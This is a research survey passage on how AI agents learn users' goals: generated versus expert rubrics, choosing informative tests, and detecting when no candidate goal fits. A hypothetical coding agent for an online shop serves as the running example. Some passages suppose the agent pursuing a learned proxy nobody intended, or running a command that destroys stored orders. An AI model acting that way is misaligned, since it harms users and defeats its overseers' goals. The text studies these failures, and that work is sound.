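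The weights require a list of goals, and the enumeration problem is that nobody has one, so the measure can't be computed for a new user. It could still be used to compare proposers on past cases. The shop could collect repairs that reviewers rejected or that caused complaints, and record the reason for each rejection or complaint and the cost of fixing the repair. It could then give a model only what the coding agent had seen before making each repair and check whether the model's candidates included the concern that later came up.

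Rare concerns that are very harmful to miss are the hardest to estimate, and they can decide the result. If the log lines had a probability of 0.005 and the difference went to the reported bug, A would lead B by 88 per cent to 81. The probabilities should also come from records of what people wanted rather than from the language model, since a model that rarely writes a goal may also give it too low a probability. The weights also partly depend on each other, because missing one goal does less harm when a similar one is on the list.

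Such records contain only the concerns that somebody noticed and reported. If a model tends to miss the same concerns that reviewers miss, its weighted coverage will look higher than it is.

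## Goals that are easy to phrase and goals that matter

Weighted coverage measures how serious it is to miss a goal, but not why a model missed it. The right fix depends on the reason. A better prompt may be enough if the model could have written the goal but didn't, whereas no prompt will elicit a goal that has no usable description.

### Four kinds of missing goal

Some goals are easy to state but so obvious that people take them for granted. The online shop's owner expects the coding agent not to send real money to customers while it tests the refund code, and wouldn't think to mention it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, has a separate category for expectations that users hold but never state.

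Some goals need a long description. The correct refund for an order may depend on tax, gift cards, discount codes and delivery charges, with different rules in each country. "Calculate refunds correctly" is accurate but leaves the agent to guess the rules, and a full statement of them could run to several pages.

People can also recognise something they can't describe. A programmer who has maintained the shop's code for years may reject a repair because it doesn't fit the rest. They may judge such cases consistently without being able to give a rule that a newcomer could apply.

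Finally, a trained model may pursue a proxy that matches no human concept. Suppose the shop trains a neural network to predict which repairs its programmers will accept, then trains the agent to make repairs that the network scores highly. The network may have learned to reward some mixture of edit length, variable names and position in the file that happened to accompany good repairs. The agent would then pursue this mixture, which nobody wants or has a word for. If an engineer asks a language model what goals the agent might have learned, the answer probably won't include it.

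Sampling the model more or asking it a better question could produce the sentence about real refunds. This is less likely to produce several pages of refund rules, and it can't work when no sentence describes the proxy.

### How many expert criteria generated rubrics contain

Most of the evidence about missing goals comes from rubrics, because experts have written enough of them to compare with generated ones. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets that record which answer people preferred. The prompts cover chat, coding, science and maths, instruction following and safety.

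The researchers kept only difficult pairs. A pair qualified if its prompt combined several requirements, if the rejected answer looked better on the surface (for example, because it was at least 1.5 times as long), or if judging the pair involved several kinds of reasoning error.

Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing either answer. A senior reviewer then merged their lists and kept only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Most of the final lists have four to six criteria, including some that the prompt only implies. For example, the annotators' guidelines mention rest breaks and accessible routes for a walking tour for elderly people.

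Zhang and colleagues then compared these lists with the output of five methods that have a language model write the criteria: CheckEval, OpenRubric, Auto-Rubric, RocketEval and TICK. An open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, looked for matches. Two criteria matched only if they checked the same thing and would accept or reject essentially the same answers, so a general criterion about quality didn't match one about formatting. The share of human criteria with a match is a form of coverage in which the experts' list stands in for the full set of hypotheses:

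| Method | Average number of criteria | Human criteria found | Generated criteria with no human match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

CheckEval found the most criteria, probably because it starts from general criteria that people chose. It found only about 50% more than RocketEval, though its lists were more than three times as long.

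These figures depend on the matching rule and on the experts. When people checked 200 generated criteria, they agreed with the matching model on 79 per cent of them. Zhang and colleagues count every unmatched criterion as a hallucination, but some may be sensible criteria that the experts left out. The reviewer also removed subjective criteria, so a concern that matters to only one user would usually be missing from the experts' list.

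To measure how much the missing criteria matter, the researchers had judge models choose the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written itself and with the human rubric. These are the accuracies for four of the seven models:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
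| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

For all seven, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with the models' own. Without a rubric, some judges scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, presumably because the researchers had kept many pairs in which the worse answer looked better. The gap between human and model rubrics would therefore probably be smaller on ordinary prompts.

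The judges' mistakes don't explain the gap. On 100 of the pairs, two people chose the preferred answer 92 per cent of the time with human rubrics but only 61 per cent of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini as judge scored 83 and 54 per cent. Apparently the people followed the criteria they had, and Gemini's criteria led them to the wrong answer more often.

Sampling more rubrics didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0 per cent with four sampled rubrics and 46.8 per cent with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57 per cent. Repeated self-revision also made almost no difference. With just two randomly chosen human criteria, however, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 per cent.

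### A checklist for an impossible request

One prompt in RubricBench requests generic Java code "to handle all the cases" of converting database queries from SQL to the format of the MongoDB database. The experts considered covering every case unrealistic. Their criteria require an answer to say so, define which queries it supports, and provide working code for those.

The generated checklist treated "all the cases" as a requirement. It also required a particular programming library and code structure, which the user hadn't requested. One of the two answers claimed to handle every case but converted only some queries. The other explained that full conversion wasn't feasible and offered a limited version. The honest answer won under the human rubric but lost under the generated checklist.

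Another user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The experts' criteria required the answer to notice this and ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3 per cent and calculated a figure scored higher than one that asked for the rate.

The missing criteria in these cases are short and simple. "Says that the request can't be met in full" is as easy to write as a demand for a particular library, so wording doesn't explain why the models missed these goals. People take these goals for granted, as they do the owner's expectation about real refunds.

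The instructions to the models may explain some of the missing criteria. OpenRubric's prompt describes the model as an expert in instruction following and tells it to find every directive and constraint in the user's request. The prompt includes implied tasks, but a request that is impossible, incomplete or harmful also calls for criteria about whether to follow it. A prompt that asked for such criteria might recover some of them. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of samples and revisions but didn't test such a prompt. The problem isn't specific to OpenRubric, because on the safety prompts all the methods scored below 40 per cent with generated rubrics, compared with about 90 per cent with human ones.

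RubricBench can't measure the other kinds of missing goal, because every criterion in its answer key is a yes-or-no question that an expert was able to write. The researchers warn that lists of such questions may not capture quality in subjective tasks such as creative writing.

### Signs of a preference for easy phrasing

The best direct evidence that models favour goals that are easy to put into words comes from a smaller comparison in the same paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 574 human and 732 generated criteria from 1 to 5 on two scales. One measured rigidity, with 5 for criteria about surface features such as word counts, formatting or exact phrases, and the other measured how necessary the criterion was to what the user wanted.

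| Criteria | Human | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Most rigid | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| Least necessary | 10.1% | 17.9% |
| Rigid and unnecessary | 8.4% | 13.7% |

Generated criteria were more likely than human ones to concern things that are easy to state and check but that the user didn't need. The difference was modest. Average rigidity was 3.39 for generated criteria and 3.26 for human ones, and about 87 per cent of generated criteria weren't in the most rigid group. A single language model did all the rating.

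This comparison also doesn't test the stronger claim that models miss criteria *because* they are hard to phrase. Testing that would require checking whether the human criteria the models missed were longer or harder to state than the ones they found. HypoSpace's result that models mostly propose simple Boolean rules is consistent with the ratings, but a rule with few logical operators isn't necessarily easy to put into words.

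How much a rubric leaves out also depends on the model that writes it. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had several models write rubrics for 700 questions in medicine, finance, law and research, and used each rubric to rank eight answers. They compared each ranking with the one from an expert's rubric, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.434 for GPT-5.2, 0.406 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.275 for DeepSeek-V3.2. They also cite GER-Eval, another method in which models write their own criteria, as evidence that such criteria can match human ones poorly, particularly on factual and knowledge-heavy questions.

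These differences between models are larger than most effects of changing the number of samples or the temperature. But GPT-5.2's rubrics were also about twice as long as DeepSeek's, which may partly explain its lead.

### Criteria borrowed from experts

Rubrics that experts wrote for earlier questions may supply the missing criteria, if they are ones an expert would think of. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) takes a collection of questions with expert rubrics, finds those most similar to the new question, and puts their rubrics in the model's prompt. For medical questions, the prompt includes 20 examples.

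In one case, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' criteria include working with the post's staff to arrange transport, and deduct points for recommending manoeuvres she can't perform on herself. Without examples, Qwen3-14B wrote mostly general criteria about urgency and transfer. With retrieved rubrics, it added steps to take while waiting for transport and a penalty for ignoring the post's limited resources. Neither list mentioned the manoeuvres.

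Across the test questions, retrieval reduced the share of expert criteria that the model missed from 56.4 to 41.2 per cent. A criterion counted as missed if no generated criterion had a similarity of at least 0.2 to it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentages depend on this threshold, and at 0.1 retrieval left only 2.4 per cent missing, so the difference between the methods is more meaningful than either percentage. Retrieval also increased the share of pairs of generated criteria that were too similar from 12.6 to 17.0 per cent.

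On 300 medical questions, the rank correlation between scores from generated rubrics and scores from expert rubrics rose from 0.426 to 0.545. With twenty randomly chosen examples, the correlation was 0.466, so about a third of the gain came from seeing any expert rubrics, relevant or not.

Missing goals may not account for all of that third. In the printed list for the woman in labour, the model without examples gave negative points to five criteria that describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency, so a good answer would lose points for meeting them. The list written with retrieval contains this mistake once. Examples can teach a model how to score criteria as well as which ones to include.

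Retrieval could find the log lines if a rubric for one of the shop's earlier repairs mentioned them. Many workplaces don't keep rubrics, but they do keep comments. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, learn criteria from comments that experts attach to particular passages in a document. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the comments and writes a first rubric.
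2. A model uses the rubric to predict what the expert would say about each marked passage, and notes which criteria it used.
3. Another model compares each prediction with the real comment and gives it a score from 0 to 10.
4. A model revises the rubric, using the scores and the criteria behind each prediction. It can add a criterion for a concern that the predictions missed, split one that is too broad or remove a duplicate.

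The system repeats steps 2 to 4 ten times and keeps the rubric that predicts best on comments set aside for this purpose. For research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine. One new criterion was about literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

The gains were small for comments that people had actually written. The average prediction score rose from 3.00 without a rubric to 3.42 with one for research proposals, and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. On seven other tasks, the average rose from about 2.2 to 4.6, but the researchers had constructed those comments from existing expert rubrics.

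The test of whether the method recovers expert criteria has the same limitation. On six of the constructed tasks, a language model scored how well the learned rubric covered the expert one. Revision raised this score by an average of 1.17 points out of 10, with a penalty of 0.19 points for unnecessary criteria. The gain ranged from zero in education to 3.80 points in health. The comments came from the rubrics that the system had to recover, so they were more likely than ordinary comments to hint at the relevant criteria. In a real workplace, people may not comment on a goal that everyone takes for granted.

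### Criteria that the model could have written itself

Two other methods add no expert knowledge about the question, so their gains suggest how much a model could have written but left out.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in a rubric by having a language model write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a review model approves the change. In an illustrative example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, and the revised one also checks the location.

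After up to seven rounds, Rubric Armor's rubrics identified the preferred answer in 77.1 per cent of pairs, averaged across nine sets, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics written directly from the question. The best competing method scored 3.12 points lower than Rubric Armor. The rubrics barely grew in length, so most of the gain came from better criteria. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent when the attacking model only described possible defects, without writing an answer that contained them. Models, like people, may find it easier to spot a fault in an answer than to think of it beforehand.

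This test didn't measure how many of an expert's criteria the attacks recovered. It also included maths and knowledge questions, on which a rubric can improve just by stating the right answer. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the attacks. On JudgeBench, which includes such questions, rubrics written directly by GPT-4.1 scored 61.5 per cent and those by GLM-5.1 scored 85.4 per cent. Attacks raised the GPT-4.1 score by about three points and the GLM-5.1 score by about one.

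An attacking model might well write a repair that rewords the shop's log lines. The second model would have to identify this as a defect, which it probably couldn't do without information about the accounts department.

GenRubric uses agreement among a model's own rubrics. In training, the model samples eight rubrics for a question, and a fixed language model writes one answer to suit each rubric. Every rubric then scores every answer. The main part of the reward for rubric *i* is

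reward = (1/m) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ / Pⱼ

where m is the number of valid rubrics, sᵢⱼ is the score that rubric *j* gives to the answer written for rubric *i*, and Pⱼ is the highest score that rubric *j* allows. A rubric earns a high reward if an answer written to satisfy it also satisfies the others.

An 8-billion-parameter model started with a rank correlation of 0.169 with the expert rubrics. Supervised training on about 207,000 questions with generated rubrics raised this to 0.324, and the self-training raised it to 0.452, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.434. On professional questions outside the training domains, the final model scored 0.210, compared with 0.122 at the start, though each question there had only three answers to rank.

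The self-training used no new human labels, so the model must already have been able to write many of the criteria that improved its agreement with experts. Part of the improvement may come from length, since GenRubric's rubrics are about twice as long as GPT-5.2's.

This reward gives no credit for an unusual criterion. Suppose one of the eight rubrics for a repair has a criterion about preserving log lines. The other seven rubrics don't score log lines, so they give an answer no extra points for preserving them. The rubric's own score doesn't improve either, because the criterion raises both the points earned and the maximum. A small separate bonus for criteria on which the answers differ could give the log lines some credit. But the main reward favours criteria that the model already writes often, which helps with goals that most users share and does little for rare ones.

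These results suggest that models could write many of the expert criteria they leave out, given better examples or training. But retrieval still left about two in five expert criteria missing by its own measure, and even the best rank correlations with expert scoring were far from 1.

### Goals that nobody has put into words

All these methods produce sentences, so they can't by themselves recover a goal that a person recognises but can't describe. Before language models could write usable criteria, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) warned in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that some of what users want may lack "a simple, crisp formalization", in which case a system would have to learn it from examples. They compared this with image recognition, where a neural network learns from labelled pictures to distinguish cats from dogs without a definition of either.

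They propose training a neural network on a user's feedback and using the network as the reward. This assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The shop's programmer could label a hundred repairs by whether they fit the rest of the code, and the network might learn the distinction without anyone stating it.

Language models have weakened earlier cautions about formal specifications, because they can apply rules that aren't formal. For example, a model that has read the program can apply "Match the style of the surrounding code". This works only if the model and the programmer agree on what counts as a match, and Clifford and colleagues found that different models often apply the same principle differently.

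In RubricBench, people who followed the experts' written criteria chose the preferred answer in 92 per cent of the pairs they judged, so few of those preferences seem to have depended on something the criteria couldn't express. That may not hold for tasks where taste matters more, especially as a reviewer had removed subjective criteria from the lists.

A neural reward can represent goals that are hard to describe briefly, but it can also learn a proxy that is hard to describe briefly. Leike and colleagues see an advantage in having a separate reward function, because engineers can examine it to find out what an agent is trained to pursue. If the reward function is a neural network, engineers need some way to discover what it has learned.

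The simplest way to find out what rule a model is following would be to ask it. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested this in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* with ArticulateRules, a dataset of rules that are very easy to state. The model had to label strings of five words or numbers true or false according to a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". Tricky inputs tested whether it had learned exactly that rule. If the word was "paris", for example, an input might include "parisian".

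The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 until it labelled more than 90 per cent of both ordinary and tricky inputs correctly for ten kinds of rule. When they asked it to state the rule, it got none right in 200 attempts. After they trained it on correct explanations of other rules, it still scored zero on seven of the ten kinds and above 15 per cent on only one. Without this extra training, the model beat chance on only about half of the kinds when choosing between the right rule and a wrong one.

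GPT-4 did much better, stating the rule correctly 72 per cent of the time for the three kinds of rule it applied best. But GPT-4 learned the rule from examples in its prompt, which it could reread while writing its explanation, whereas GPT-3 had learned it through training. GPT-4's result is therefore little evidence of whether a model can describe what it learned in training. Sherburn and colleagues did most of this work by mid-2023, and newer models may well do better.

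GPT-3 failed to state rules that can be written in a few words of English. So a trained reward model's goal may have a description even if the model can't explain what it rewards, and an engineer may be able to find that description by studying the model's scores.

A plausible explanation isn't proof either, even if it predicts every answer in a test. The researchers point out that a model that seems to look for "lizard" might look for either "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk". The two rules give the same answer for every input that doesn't contain "zyrpluk".

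## Choosing tests that separate hypotheses, and noticing that one is missing

An input that contains "zyrpluk" but not "lizard" would show whether the model looks for both words. A separating test for goals is likewise a situation or question on which two reward hypotheses disagree. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning were choosing such situations before language models could write hypotheses, so their methods start from a fixed set of candidate rewards.

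### Choosing environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why behaviour can fail to reveal a reward. One, which they call representational unidentifiability, arises because adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number only changes the units. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can tell these rewards apart, but the difference doesn't matter. Experiments also can't rule out the reward that gives every state zero.

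Experimental unidentifiability, in contrast, can disappear when the agent acts in more environments. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may get a reward only from x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which lies on the way. If the experimenter moves the walls so that y is close and x is far, the agent's route shows whether it gets any reward from y.

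Amin and Singh prove that very few experiments are enough if the experimenter can decide where every action leads. Their procedure has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, which state to be in. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent stays, the state is worth at least as much as the gamble. The experimenter then changes α, which halves the range of possible values for all the states at once.

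The number of experiments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 experiments are enough, with ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to estimate the values in between.

The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally, that the experimenter sees what it would do in every state, and that the reward is defined over a known set of d states. If the description of the online shop leaves out the log lines, two versions of the program that differ only in those lines count as the same state. The procedure gives both versions the same value, so it can't detect that the person prefers one.

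Real experimenters can't redirect every action. When only a limited set of environments is available, Amin and Singh use a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where one square was worth 10 points, five squares were worth 1 point and the rest were worth nothing. Even for the best learner that saw only a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged more than 5 points.

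Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by how much the remaining uncertainty could cost. Their example is a maze with three goal squares and some lava. An expert walks to the nearest goal, so watching the same maze again and again never reveals the other two. The system therefore changes the maze after each demonstration. It samples possible rewards from its current beliefs and calculates, for each available environment T,

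regret(T) = min over policies π of the average of [V\*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)]

where V(π, R, T) is the value of policy π in environment T if the reward is R, and V\*(R, T) is the value of the best policy for that reward. The average runs over the sampled rewards. The system then asks for a demonstration in the environment with the highest regret, where even the best compromise between the candidate rewards would lose the most. An impossible maze has a regret near zero because no policy does well in it, so the system doesn't waste a demonstration there. It also ignores uncertainty about squares that no good route would ever cross.

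This method fixes the states, the actions, the available environments, the number of demonstrations and a prior over rewards before the first demonstration. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the highest regret falls to zero, the average of the candidate rewards leads to optimal behaviour in every environment in the set. The regret calculation covers only rewards with nonzero prior probability, so a regret of zero means that the candidates no longer disagree in any way that matters, even though the person's real goal may not be among them.

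### Expected information

With candidates from a language model, a common choice is the test with the highest expected information gain, the average amount by which the test's result will reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses. If each hypothesis predicts one definite outcome, the expected information gain in bits is

information = − Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the total probability of the hypotheses that predict outcome k. The score is zero if all the hypotheses predict the same outcome, and one bit if they split evenly between two.

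Suppose a language model has written the four goals for the online shop's coding agent, and the agent gives them these probabilities:

- make all the tests pass, 0.4;
- fix the reported bug, 0.3;
- fix the bug without changing the public interface, 0.2;
- fix the bug with the smallest possible edit, 0.1.

The agent can watch the person repair one of two other repositories. In the first, one of the tests is wrong. Someone who wants all the tests to pass will write code to satisfy it, and someone with any other goal will leave it failing or correct it. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so watching this repair yields an expected 0.97 bits of information. In the second, the bug can't be fixed without changing the interface. Only someone who wants the interface intact will leave the bug alone, so the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 and the expected yield is 0.72 bits. The agent should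 watch the first repair because it is expected to yield more information.

These figures assume that people always act on their goals. If the person does so only 90 per cent of the time, the repository with the wrong test yields 0.51 bits.

Expected regret can lead to the opposite choice. Suppose that breaking the interface against the person's wishes has a loss of 10 and every other mistake has a loss of 1. In the repository with the wrong test, the agent's best guess is to ignore that test. That guess is wrong with probability 0.4, so the expected regret is 0.4. In the other repository, the expected loss is 2 for changing the interface and 0.8 for leaving the bug. The best guess is to leave the bug, so the expected regret is 0.8. Expected regret therefore favors the interface question, which is less informative but has a larger loss if answered wrongly.

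### Asking questions about generated candidates

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, use expected information to clarify requests that leave something out. Their system repeats these steps:

1. A language model samples solutions that satisfy the request as it stands.
2. The model writes several possible questions.
3. The system works out how each solution would answer each question.
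4. It scores every question by how evenly the answers divide the solutions, asks the user the best one and adds the answer to the request.

Each sampled solution counts equally, because the model's own probabilities may not match what this user wants. Equal weighting was tested in a ten-question version of Twenty Questions about animals. There was no fixed list of animals, so in each round the model sampled 20 that fit the answers so far and wrote five candidate questions. Questions chosen with equal weights led the model to the right animal more effectively than questions it selected by its own judgment. Weighting the animals by the model's probabilities worked significantly worse than equal weighting. The advantage over the model's own judgment was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

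The scores depend on the sample of animals. When the researchers asked for a "diverse and representative" set of ten, the average score across 330 questions rose from 0.46 to 0.57, because the answers varied more from animal to animal. With 30 animals, the same wording raised it only from 0.58 to 0.60.

In a second experiment, the solutions were programs and the questions were software tests. The system either asked whether a proposed test was correct or gave an input and asked for the right output. A correct reference program stood in for the user. The system could run every candidate program on every proposed test, so it rarely misjudged what a candidate would do. After at most four questions per problem, the selected tests led to a correct program more often than tests that the model wrote without comparing candidates. Asking for an output gave more information than asking a yes-or-no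 question, but a real user would need more effort to answer.

If every sampled program handles an empty shopping cart the same way, a question about empty carts scores zero, even if the user wants something else. The paper leaves open how the system should decide that it has asked enough. If the system stopped when no question scored well, it would stop as soon as the candidates agreed, even if they were all wrong.

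### Experiments that revise the hypotheses

Some systems also rewrite their hypotheses as they get results. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes one that plays a version of Zendo, a game in which players discover a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks. The player sees one arrangement that follows the rule, then builds seven more and learns after each whether it follows the rule. Finally, the player judges eight new arrangements, half of which follow the rule.

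The system keeps a small pool of rules in English. After every experiment, GPT-4 Turbo revises the rules that explain the results worst and leaves the best ones unchanged. Another model translates each rule into code, and the system weights the rules by how well they fit all the results so far, with a mild preference for short ones. GPT-4 Turbo also proposes experiments that would support or refute the rules, and the system runs the one it expects to be most informative.

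The system averaged 6.55 out of 8, compared with 5.26 for people on the same games and 6.18 for a system that generated its rules from all the results at once and then refined them. In a second game, where the player works out which objects activate a machine, the first system solved 35 per cent of the tasks perfectly and the other solved 15 per cent.

The researchers then changed only the way the system chose its Zendo experiments:

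| Method of choosing experiments | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| The language model picks one | 4.72 |
| A simple program builds arrangements at random | 5.84 |
| The system picks the most informative of the model's proposals | 6.55 |

Guessing would score 4, so the language model's own experiments were barely useful. Its proposals also added little, because the system scored the same 6.55 when it picked the most informative of ten random arrangements. The language model was useful here for writing rules and not for choosing experiments.

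The information calculation covers only the rules in the current pool, so a rule that hasn't been written yet doesn't affect which arrangement the system builds next. The result of that test may later lead the model to write the missing rule.

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) applies the same loop to scientific models. A language model proposes the form of an equation, Bayesian inference scores it, and the system chooses further experiments. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) also builds on the loop, but moves the calculation of expected information into training. The method rewards a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, for asking questions with high expected information about a fixed list of 200 animals, and GPT-5 judges the answer for each animal. The trained model then asks good questions without sampling candidates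 first. It took 39 seconds to play a game, compared with about 40 minutes for a method that estimates expected information during play.

A version trained on lists of diseases also asked better questions in simulated medical consultations. A separate model using its questions reached the right diagnosis in 90.2 per cent of 92 cases from specialties outside the training set, up from 84.8 per cent before training. This gain of five cases could be chance.

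### Eliminating hypotheses with verbal feedback

People often react to an action in words, and a comment can rule out far more possibilities than a mark can. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that receives comments but never sees its reward. Suppose it has to find a solution with five steps and ten options for each. The paper's measure of difficulty is on the order of 100,000 if the feedback shows only whether the whole solution is right, 50 if it identifies the first mistake, and 5 if it also corrects that mistake.

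Their algorithm, HELiX, starts with a set of written hypotheses about the task. A verifier checks each one against the feedback and gives it a penalty if the two conflict. In each round, HELiX does the following:

1. It keeps the hypotheses whose average penalty is close to the lowest.
2. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise it takes the action that promises the highest reward under any of them. Either the action turns out well or the feedback counts against the hypothesis that recommended it.

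Xu and colleagues prove that the learner's average loss per round shrinks towards zero if the feedback is informative, the verifier interprets it properly and the true hypothesis is in the set. In practice, a language model writes a sample of hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, this method generally earned more reward in the games Battleship and Minesweeper than having the model reason to a single action. The researchers say it is uncertain how well current models can propose plausible hypotheses, so the guarantee for the full set doesn't apply to the sample.

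### A goal that no test looks for

Suppose the person also wants to keep users' data intact, but the language model didn't write this goal. A third repository has a bug that a single command can fix, but the command overwrites the stored orders. If all four listed goals predict that the person will run it, the scores are:

| Repository | Goal with a different prediction | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
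| One test is wrong | Make all the tests pass | 0.97 bits |
| The fix requires an interface change | Keep the interface | 0.72 bits |
| The quickest fix overwrites stored orders | None | 0 bits |

The agent has no reason to choose the third repository, although it would learn the most there. If the list had included the missing goal with a probability of 5 per cent, the third repository would have scored 0.29 bits. That is still the lowest score of the three, but the agent might have reached it after the other tests.

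Kriz and colleagues tested a similar gap by training one version of their model on a list of 100 mammals while telling it to guess animals of any kind. On that list, "Is it a mammal?" yields almost no information, because the answer is always yes. When the hidden animal was not a mammal, this version did significantly worse than both a version trained on 100 varied animals and the untrained model. It also did worse than the varied-animal version when the animal was a mammal.

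Because the list in this method doesn't come from the model being trained, designers can include hypotheses that the model would rarely write.

HELiX has a related weakness. If the command that overwrites the orders is the best action under all four goals, HELiX runs it in its second step. Suppose the person replies, "You've destroyed our records." The reply conflicts equally with all four goals, because the command was best under each. HELiX compares each goal's penalty with the lowest one, so all four survive. The version with a language model can do better, because the model reads the reply before it writes the next hypotheses.

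Even an ordinary series of tests can go wrong when the true goal is not among the hypotheses. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) describes biased beliefs, and a system that uses them to choose its next test may keep investigating differences that don't matter.

### Measuring how poorly every hypothesis fits

In 2018, Bobu and colleagues reduced the harm from pushes that the robot arm had no feature to explain. In their 2020 article, Bobu and colleagues extend the idea to full demonstrations and treat the robot's confidence as something to infer along with the goal. The probability that a person with goal θ demonstrates the movement x is

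P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β C(x, θ)) / Σ exp(−β C(x′, θ))

where C(x, θ) is the cost of the movement under that goal and the sum runs over the possible movements. Most earlier methods fix β in advance. With β at 0, the person moves at random, and with a very high β the person almost always picks the cheapest movement. The robot instead considers many combinations of θ and β and updates the probability of each. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every goal, no goal explains the demonstration, and the robot can raise a flag and ask for clarification. In other settings it can ignore the input and carry on.

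The weights in θ need a fixed overall size for this to work. Otherwise the robot could double all the weights and halve β without changing any prediction, so β would have no meaning. Amin and Singh describe this ambiguity about units.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that represents three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping a cup near the table, the robot gave the highest probability to the right goal and the highest available β. After a real, slightly clumsy demonstration, it still identified the right goal, but with a lower β. A third demonstration simulated someone who wanted the cup kept away from their body, and the robot had no feature for that distance. It spread its probability almost evenly over all the goals, at the lowest values of β.

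The coding agent could use the same calculation. Suppose that in the third repository, running the command has a cost of 0 under every listed goal, leaving the bug has a cost of 1, and the person leaves the bug. Whichever goal the person has, the probability of this choice is 12 per cent with β at 2 and 50 per cent with β at 0. Three such choices favour a β of 0 over a β of 2 by about 74 to one, which is a strong sign that something is missing from the list of goals.

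A low β can also occur because someone is tired or new to the program and may make choices that fit no goal. The agent can look for a pattern in these choices, since careless mistakes should occur in all kinds of jobs, while refusals over users' data will occur only when a repair touches the data.

Whether the agent estimates β for each job or for the whole record also matters. If the person has made 20 ordinary choices that all the goals predicted well, those choices favour a β of 2 over a β of 0 by about 80,000 to one. A single refusal favours a β of 0 by about four to one, so it barely changes an estimate based on the whole record.

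The most serious failure, which Bobu and colleagues warn of, occurs when a wrong goal explains the person's input fairly well. For example, if the command that overwrites the orders comes with a long script, the refusal fits the wrong goal "make the smallest edit". The agent would then raise that goal's probability and keep β high. Bobu and colleagues expect that only much more input can solve this, because a wrong goal that explains each input on its own will eventually fail to explain them all together. They call for more work on how to ask people for varied input.

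### An option for "none of these"

A learner can also add to its list the hypothesis that the person's goal is missing, as the early version of Ma and colleagues' dialogue system did with its "Unspecified Goal". It is hard to decide what this hypothesis predicts. Suppose it has a prior of 1 per cent and gives each of ten possible actions a probability of 10 per cent. If every specific goal gives the person's refusal a probability of one in a thousand, one refusal raises the probability of a missing goal to about 50 per cent, and a second raises it to 99 per cent.

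But the vague option becomes less probable whenever the listed goals predict well. If they give the person's choice a probability of 90 per cent in each of ten ordinary repairs, the odds against the option grow to about 345 billion to one, and the agent would then need six refusals to favour it. The real missing goal, "fix the bug and keep users' data intact", would have predicted those repairs as well as "fix the reported bug" did. The record is therefore evidence against the person acting at random, but not against a goal being missing. One remedy is to reset the option's probability to 1 per cent before each new decision, so that a single surprising choice can still make a difference, though this also makes false alarms more common.

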